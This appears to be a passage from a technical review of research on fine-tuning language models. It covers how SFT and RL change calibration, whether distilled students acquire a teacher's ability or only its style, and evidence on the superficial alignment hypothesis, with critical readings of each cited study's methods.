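Even when those conditions hold, the loss trains the model to give accurate probabilities for what demonstrators write next, including any misconceptions they share. Stated confidence has an even weaker basis. A demonstrator who has looked up an answer can reasonably write "certainly", but a model that learns to copy the word hasn't looked anything up.

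### Base models and their released versions

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. It plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. The model was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report for this finding, and argues that calibration gets worse because developers generally don't measure it.

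Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the same comparison with six newer pairs of models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the option letters. They tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

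| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no chat template | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Using the chat template raised them by another 1.1 points and 0.027. With the template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence. The post-trained models were also worse calibrated than their base models when asked for their confidence directly, whether through P(True), stated percentages or verbal ratings.

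Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's turn or in the assistant's own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer itself. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, average confidence was 16 points higher with P(True), 18 points higher with stated percentages and 27 points higher with verbal ratings. Stated percentages rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

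They therefore suggest moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it, which lowered ECE without retraining. But these models were already overconfident, so almost any prompt that lowered their confidence would have reduced ECE. The improvement doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How much of the change comes from SFT?

Released models have usually been through SFT and then preference training or RL, so comparing them with base models can't show which stage changed their calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran SFT and then RL on LLaMA-7B themselves. SFT generally harmed calibration, and more passes over the data harmed it further. Training on Alpaca, a set of similar-looking answers written by a GPT model, did more harm than training on the same number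 of more varied answers written by volunteers. The harm was much smaller with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones. Three passes of RL after SFT made no significant difference to calibration, but the team used LoRA for the RL too, which may have limited its effect.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on trivia questions. It measured agreement among sampled answers using semantic entropy, which reflects how many different meanings the answers have.

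| ECE by type of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The later stages made token probabilities less reliable and the other two measures more reliable. The base model's probabilities for the final model's answers had an ECE of 0.027. If the base model is about as well calibrated on its own answers, SFT accounts for roughly three quarters of the total rise in ECE in the first row.

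Some of that rise may reflect confidence in wording more than in facts. If a model gives the three tokens of "The answer is" a probability of 0.99 each and the name that follows 0.50, the average is 0.87. SFT raises the probability of the phrasing, which raises the average even if the probability of the name stays the same. Agreement doesn't depend on phrasing, and Nakkiran and colleagues found less harm from SFT when they used it to compare three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were both better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO.

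*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) isolates the effect of SFT by fine-tuning six models on translation, question answering and school mathematics. It compares 12 confidence scores before and after, using a ranking measure that is 1 when confidence orders outputs perfectly by quality and 0 when it does no better than chance. Ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104.

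That near-even split may come from the scoring. Average token probability measures confidence, while average token entropy measures uncertainty, so a fair comparison has to reverse one of them. The changes reported for the two measures were almost exactly opposite in all 18 combinations of model and task, such as +0.63 and −0.64 for BART on question answering, which suggests that the study reversed neither. On average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Part of the improvement may come from the models learning the task.

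A model's confidence can become better at ranking its outputs even as it drifts too high. Between the first pass over the data and the end of training, some outputs became more probable but worse, while others became less probable but better. The first group was larger in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the first group made up 51% of outputs and the second 12%. For Flan-T5, the second group was larger on all three tasks.

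The study reports the opposite drift, towards underconfidence, for a score based on agreement between samples. This finding is less secure. The score uses BLEU, a measure of word overlap. A version using METEOR, a similar measure, moved in the opposite direction in all 18 combinations, so at least one of the two scores may have the wrong sign.

SFT can also make a model's confidence more reliable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used seven tasks to further train a version of Qwen3 4B that had already been through RL. SFT cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT improved calibration, bringing ECE down to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content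 moderation. GRPO improved accuracy more but left most confidence scores near 100%.

In both studies, SFT trained the same token that the researchers later used to measure confidence. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, Xie and colleagues' data included questions about whether the model's own answer was correct, with "Yes" or "No" as the label. If 60% of a certain kind of answer are right, the model minimizes its loss by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.6.

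RL that scores answers only as right or wrong has a different optimum. If one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that samples them in those proportions scores 0.58 on average, while one that always gives the first answer scores 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when the evidence is mixed. Reward models can add to the problem because they tend to favour confident answers, whether or not those answers are right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes recalibrating them for this reason.

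### Fewer different answers

Sharpening has another drawback when a system can check answers and try again. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give the final answer without reasoning, then measured pass@k on 500 other problems.

| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
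|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more training, the model became more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. Its confidence in its most probable answer rose throughout training, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right.

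An example with two problems shows how this can happen. One model assigns probability 1 to the right answer to the first problem and to a wrong answer to the second, so its pass@k is 50% for every k. Another assigns probability 0.1 to the right answer to each problem, so its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@k is 1 − 0.9^k, which reaches 52% after seven attempts and 99% after 50.

The effect was much milder when the team trained on worked solutions. Over five passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%, and pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 60.9%, slightly below its peak of 61.7% after the third pass. The steep losses in the table may therefore overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer.

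To limit confidence, Chen, Raventós and the rest of the team changed the loss to

L = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability of the demonstrated answer and N is the planned number of attempts. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that at least one attempt gives that answer. With N = 1, this is the SFT loss. With N = 256, the update is 88% as strong as in SFT when p is 0.001, 21% as strong when p is 0.01, and almost zero when p is 0.1. Training stops pushing once 256 attempts are very likely to include the answer.

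With worked solutions, N = 64 and five passes over the training data, an approximate version of this loss raised pass@64 from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. The team also trained five theorem-proving models with different limits on confidence, including one with the ordinary SFT loss. Together, the five models proved 62.2% of the test theorems, while the ordinary model alone proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts.

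This loss preserves variety in the model's answers but does not keep its probabilities calibrated. A model trained with a large N may give an answer a probability of 0.05 when the evidence justifies a much higher one.

### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T without changing the model itself. Developers choose T to make confidence match accuracy on labelled examples. T = 2 would undo the doubling of logits described earlier. In Tan and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions from 0.173 to 0.023. But when they fitted T on one set of questions and used it on another, ECE was 0.089 higher on average than on the original set. Temperature scaling also can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model gives both a probability of 0.99. Sampling at a higher temperature brings back variety but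 also makes nonsense more likely.

Tan and colleagues' own method needs no labelled answers. It uses the base model's estimate of how probable the fine-tuned model's answer is, which reduced the same ECE from 0.173 to 0.031. On a harder set of questions, ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246. A simple linear map from the fine-tuned model's internal activations to the base model's worked nearly as well, so post-training seems to leave much of the information about uncertainty in the network.

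Label smoothing lowers the SFT target for the demonstrated token from a probability of 1 to, for example, 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the whole vocabulary. This removes the incentive to approach certainty, but it sets the same limit whether or not the model has good grounds to be certain. If each token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 12%. An entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards spreading probability without showing which alternatives are plausible.

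*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a "smoothed" SFT loss kept entropy higher than plain SFT did in a model that describes images. But the formula as written also penalizes the model when bad answers become too probable, so it adds contrast as well as smoothing.

Developers can also score confidence directly. The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, while one given with 10% confidence gets 0.01. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes RL that rewards calibration as well as correctness. On questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 7B trained this way reached an accuracy of 61.3% and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 61.7% and 0.38 when only correctness was rewarded. On other kinds of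 questions, the ECE was 0.20 with the calibration reward and 0.48 without it.

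## Does an imitating model acquire its teacher's style or its ability?

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, a process called distillation, a confident tone is among the first things it picks up. In early 2023, that tone misled many people about how good such students were. Developers had begun to fine-tune freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap form of distillation, and the developers of one such student, Vicuna, rated its quality at about 90% of that of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students like this had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

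### The False Promise study

The team gathered ChatGPT answers that were already public. They took about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users post their chats, and added some 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 from chat servers. The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The amount of ChatGPT output used for SFT ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens across the experiments.

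About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair. The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On benchmarks, however, accuracy stayed flat or fell as imitation data grew. This held for MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Starting from a larger base model steadily improved accuracy on all three. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the gap between the students and ChatGPT came mainly from pretraining, and that a fine-tuning set about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data could not close it. This conclusion is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mainly selects format and style.

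They also measured how closely LLaMA matched ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Measure | LLaMA before SFT | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
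| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student had picked up ChatGPT's tone after training on 20 million tokens. After 150 million, its responses resembled ChatGPT's in these respects almost as much as ChatGPT's responses resembled each other.

One question in the paper asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm. REINFORCE learns from the total score of each attempt, which depends heavily on luck. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates what score to expect, so the model can learn from the difference between the actual and expected scores. This makes the updates less noisy. ChatGPT's answer explains most of this correctly. The student's answer has the same opening overview, kind of list and closing summary, but its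 list includes the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the student's answer completely inaccurate.

### Why did the raters miss it?

Raters can see within seconds that an answer is fluent and well organised, but to notice that it is wrong they must know the subject or look it up, and the crowd workers had no particular expertise. The team also removed programming prompts from the comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably. This was sensible, but it excluded an area where the student models were weak and where running the code easily exposes mistakes.

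A more knowledgeable judge did not fully solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of comparison followed the same trends as the workers', with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

The 70% figure is also close to what random choice would give. A worker who picked at random from "the student", "ChatGPT" and "equal" would favour the student or call a tie two thirds of the time. The workers weren't simply guessing, since their ratings rose when the student had a larger base model, but many may have been unable to tell the answers apart.

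Benchmark scores also depend on the form of an answer. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a chatty sentence that contains the right name can score zero. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that some scores fell because conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks in this way. The falling scores are therefore weak evidence that imitation removed knowledge, though the flat scores are decent evidence that it added little. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test questions during training, which would exaggerate the gap between it and the imitation models.

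### Broad and narrow imitation

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which means copying everything a teacher model does, from local (or narrow) imitation, which means copying it on a single task. For local imitation, they took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. In a typical seed pair, the question is what the bird in *The Lion King* is called, and the answer is "Zazu".

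| Score on Natural Questions | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger student.

The 6,000 pairs are unlikely to have contained the answers to many of the test questions. Training on them probably taught the student to recall facts from pretraining and state them in a few words. The broad data gave much less practice at this, although it also contained many questions. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT queries, 16% were general questions, which would be about 8,000 in the whole set. ChatGPT answered those in its usual conversational style, and training on them did not help. So the match between the training examples and the task seems to have mattered more than the number of questions.

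Narrow imitation may have made the model guess more, which this benchmark can't detect. Some of the 6,000 answers probably contained facts that LLaMA did not know, and Gudibande and colleagues cite Schulman's warning about such examples. Natural Questions does not penalize wrong guesses, so more guessing would not lower the score.

To imitate ChatGPT successfully across a broad range of tasks, the student would need ChatGPT's knowledge of every subject users might raise. The team thought acquiring that knowledge would take a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

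### Which parts of a reasoning trace matter?

Newer teacher models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try approaches, abandon those that fail and check their results. Students trained on these traces often become much better at mathematics, so imitation can do more than copy surface features such as ChatGPT's lists. The students might improve because they learn the mathematics in the traces, a useful way of working, or merely the habit of writing at length.

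To test whether a model acquires its teacher's style or its ability, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct reasoning traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with traces damaged in different ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
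|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

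The first figure is the mean of the untrained student's four scores. The paper's table gives 56.7, which doesn't match those scores. Small differences mean little, because one of the four benchmarks is the 2024 AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. The digit experiment doesn't fully support the claim about content. A random digit is right a tenth of the time, so when the researchers replace 70% of digits with random ones, the right digit still appears in 37% of cases and each wrong digit in only 7%. If the student can infer the right digit from context, it can minimise the SFT loss on this data and still rank that digit first. When they replace every digit, all ten become equally common, and a student minimises the loss by writing digits at random. This may be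 why the score collapses only when every digit is replaced. SFT can average out a lot of random noise, and the students had probably learned arithmetic long before this training.

The evidence on structure is stronger, and it suggests that the student doesn't benefit from surface style. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the reasoning steps, the student used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but it scored 53.5, no better than without training. After training on shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Both students copied the style and gained almost nothing. A student that never saw the typical words gained nearly as much as one that did. The training helped when each step followed from the last, and this logical order is part of the reasoning's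 substance even when some of the numbers are wrong.

### Ten examples with the wrong answers

In a more extreme experiment, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025, *The Emperor's New Reasoning*) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over only ten step-by-step solutions and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
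| Solutions with a wrong answer | 62.6 |
| Solutions with shuffled steps | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Solutions to a different problem | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

In their survey of SFT for reasoning, Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that SFT mainly teaches a model to imitate a format. The ten examples can't have taught the student much mathematics, but that leaves two explanations with different implications.

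The student may already have been able to solve the problems but failed to format its answers so that the scoring software could parse them. In that case, the gain would reflect better formatting rather than greater ability. There is some reason to suspect this, because the paper reports inconsistent scores for the untrained model, such as 21.6 on the College Math benchmark in one table and 37.5 in another.

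The examples may instead have brought out an ability that the student already had but seldom used. A model that writes out its steps can use each intermediate result to work out the next one. The student trained to give only final answers could no longer do this, and its score fell to 8.3. Because writing out the steps is part of how the model calculates, a gain from this change in format need not be superficial.

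Both explanations require the model to have the ability from the start, and results from other models fit that. On a slightly larger set of six benchmarks, the same ten examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 34.5 to 57.3, but DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9 to 10.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 3.7 to 3.9. DeepSeek-Math had plenty of room to improve, since its developers' own instruction-tuned version, which was trained for much longer, scores 37.8.

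Yang and colleagues also found that with ten examples from each of several problem sets, the student averaged 65.3 on four benchmarks, and that it never did better with up to 2,500 from each. They take this as a sign that the student had finished learning the format and that SFT could teach it nothing deeper. But the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averages only 66.8 on those benchmarks, so the student had little left to gain by imitating it.

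### What shortest solutions leave out

A textbook proof leaves out the author's failed attempts. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that a model trained only on solutions like this can fail to learn how to recover from a wrong step.

They represent reasoning as a search through a network of paths. W branches lead from a fork to W possible targets. Each branch has K pairs of junctions in a row, and L parallel paths join the two junctions of each pair. The model picks each move based only on the previous one, and it has no information about which branch leads to the target, so it has to search.

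The demonstrations show the shortest route to each target, which never turns back. After SFT on these, the model goes straight to the end of whichever branch it enters. If the target isn't there, it has to return to the fork. On the way back, at each pair of junctions, it must choose between one path that continues towards the fork and L paths that lead to the dead end again. No demonstration covered this choice, so the model still makes it at random and gets past each pair with a probability of roughly 1/L. When it picks wrongly, it goes forward to the dead end, as it was trained to do, and must start the return again.

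The expected search time is therefore proportional to W × L^K. RL that rewards reaching the target and penalizes long routes teaches the model to keep retreating until it reaches the fork, which reduces the time to the order of W × K. With 3 branches (W), 5 parallel paths (L) and 10 pairs (K), W × L^K is about 29 million and W × K is 30.

This theorem concerns a very simple model, whereas a language model conditions on everything it has generated so far and is pretrained on text in which people notice and correct their own mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that SFT reshapes behaviour without creating new abilities, but it doesn't support a claim that general. Wei and Kim also prove that ordinary SFT on the RL-trained model's own traces, including wrong turns, teaches a student to backtrack just as efficiently, so the problem here is the choice of demonstrations, not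 the SFT loss.

Li and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model. Besides deleting reasoning steps from their traces, they trained the same student on short solutions from a public dataset. The student's average score fell from 54.2 to 43.8, while training on long traces raised it to 66.3.

### Imitated "aha" passages

One way to include wrong turns in demonstrations is to use traces with "aha moments", passages in which the teacher visibly stops and reconsiders. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell sharply when they trained image-and-text models on such traces. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic fell from 31.8 to 21.3 after SFT on 55,000 examples with "aha" passages. The researchers attribute the drop to the student learning "pseudo reasoning", which resembles the teacher's reflection but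 is often hesitant, uninformative or wrong.

The "aha" passages probably didn't cause the damage, though. SFT on 25,000 examples without any gave almost the same score, 21.6, and SFT on 126,000 without any gave 12.7. Something else in the data must have hurt performance. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, can't take images as input, so the researchers gave it written captions. The student therefore learned from reasoning about detailed descriptions, which it would not have when it had to interpret an image itself. The researchers had also picked the 25,000 examples because the models predicted their text unusually poorly.

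The harm lasted through later training. RL alone brought Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct to 32.5, but RL after SFT on the 25,000 examples reached only 19.8. The models trained with RL alone also wrote phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", which Chen, Tu and colleagues describe as authentic reflection. Their evidence is a count of four expressions, which can't show whether a model reconsidered anything, and models that used the expressions more did not necessarily score higher.

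A drop like this can happen even when the student still has the ability. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that SFT on another model's outputs often made the student much worse. Its tentative explanation is that the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A small amount of further training in the student's original style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. So here imitation changed the style and hid an ability the student still had, the reverse of what happened with Yang and colleagues' ten examples.

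Students may also copy how much a teacher writes without learning when to write more. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared models with human data on six reasoning tasks and found that distilled students were as wordy as their teachers but did not adjust their effort to the difficulty of the problem as their teachers did. This can't be true of all students, because the one that Li and colleagues trained on long traces wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500, their easiest benchmark, and about 16,000 on the AIME, their hardest.

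### Does SFT make new problems solvable?

Researchers can use pass@k to test whether SFT adds a new ability or only brings out one the model already had. If SFT only brings out existing abilities, the model before SFT should solve the same problems given enough attempts.

Li and colleagues compared a student model before and after fine-tuning, and their results favour the view that fine-tuning releases ability the student already had. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, a single answer from the fine-tuned student was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original student, when a perfect checker chose the best. The original student's accuracy on this measure was still rising at 128 answers. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, gained very little from the same kind of fine-tuning.

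Other results suggest that SFT can teach more than style. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compared the solution paths that models take and found that SFT adds correct ones, while RL mostly removes incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues cite this and work by Yue and colleagues (2025) as evidence that SFT can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on chains of thought can combine simple skills to solve harder problems they have not seen. Copying a format would not be enough for that, because no demonstration shows the combined solution.

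Long solutions help reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If SFT raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve it about once in three. The model could already do every step, so in one sense SFT brought out an ability the model already had, but users now have a model that often solves a problem it almost never solved before.

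### How an evaluator can separate style from substance

For open-ended answers, Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert raters and harder prompts. An evaluator can also separate style from correctness by rewriting a right answer and a wrong one in plain and polished forms. If raters prefer the polished wrong answer to the plain right one, their scores reflect style.

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) describes a test of whether a model checks a theorem's condition or responds to words associated with the theorem. The test asks whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle with a given angle, and the correct answer is "yes" only at 90 degrees. A second version of each question includes the words "right angle" even when the angle is something else. A model that checks the angle will give the same answer to both versions, while one that has learned to associate the phrase with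 the theorem will switch to "yes". The paper reports that ordinary SFT often makes this kind of error worse.

Before crediting SFT with a gain, an evaluator should check whether the model's answers before fine-tuning were wrong or merely in a form that the scoring software couldn't parse. Comparing the two models over many attempts also helps, but only if the evaluator reads the reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts.

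## Can fine-tuning change more than format and tone?

The student models that picked up ChatGPT's tone without its knowledge fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

People often conflate three claims about fine-tuning: that a little data is enough, that only a few parameters need to change, and that the model learns nothing new. None of them follows from the others. A single sentence can teach a model a new fact, so success with a small dataset doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Training could also change every parameter slightly and add only a polite tone.

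### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from a research dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

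Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL. As in the False Promise study, random choice would have given about 67%, because ties count in LIMA's favour. LIMA clearly lost to GPT-4, but came surprisingly close for a model trained on so few demonstrations. It beat a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations.

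Further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that the choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness. Filtering the answers for quality and style, while keeping their number at 2,000, raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's training set contained no conversations with more than one exchange. When the team added 30, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so this is good evidence that SFT can bring out an ability the model already gained in pretraining.

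The ratings are weaker evidence about abilities in general. Most of the prompts asked for things like advice, explanations or creative writing, and the raters judged which answer they preferred. Gudibande and colleagues found in the same year that such ratings can stay high when accuracy doesn't improve.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked at which tokens fine-tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's chosen token.

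In answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens were the ones the base model ranked first, and 92.2% were among its top three. Two models trained with SFT alone gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three were often stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the base and tuned models differed most near the start of an answer.

This method makes the base model look more capable than it is by itself, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model wrote. Once an answer begins "The capital of France is", almost any model will continue with "Paris". The base model had trouble starting an answer instead of writing another quiz question.

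Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important. If a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus in a 200-token solution, only 0.5% of the tokens change, but the result is wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues from its own analysis that reasoning ability may be less superficial than this earlier work suggested.

If a base model mainly needs help getting started, a prompt might be enough. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polished assistant. The prompt stays the same for every question. They tested it on 1,000 requests, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

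| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RL) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RL) |

For two of the three models, a fixed prompt matched or beat fine-tuning without changing any parameters. Style had a large effect on the ratings. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 when given plainly written examples and no general instructions. Its factual accuracy rating was 3.56 with the plain examples and 4.16 with URIAL, even though URIAL adds no facts about most of the test questions. Either the polished style helped the model use more of the facts it had learned, or the judge gave credit for the style itself.

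Lin and colleagues noted that models using URIAL were still weak at coding and mathematics, and that such tasks might need training. They did not claim that a prompt could replace fine-tuning in every case.

### Where more demonstrations keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tasks with answers that can be checked. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples and found that accuracy followed a power law:

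accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and a and b depend on the model and the task. A larger b means a flatter curve. The last column follows from their fitted values of b.

| Task | Largest training set | Relative gain from doubling the data, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 9.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts (SubQA) | 2,700 | 9.3% |
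| Instruction following (IFEval), trained on Conifer | 5,000 | 6.0% |
| Instruction following (IFEval), trained on Dolly | 15,000 | 3.3% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 3.0% |

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the curve gives accuracies of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so accuracy must level off before then. Larger models in the same family started higher and usually stayed ahead.

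Part of the improvement may come from longer training. The team trained each model for three passes over its data, which at the batch sizes used meant about 150 updates for 100 examples and about 1,400 for 7,500. LIMA's team made 15 passes over its small dataset. Training on 100 examples for 1,400 updates would have shown how much of the gain requires additional examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This breakdown separates style from accuracy better than an overall score does, although it relies on another model's judgement.

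They compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and the other on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. On GSM8K, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it rated the first model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. Researchers who relied on such a judge would have concluded that LIMA's demonstrations were far better for mathematics.

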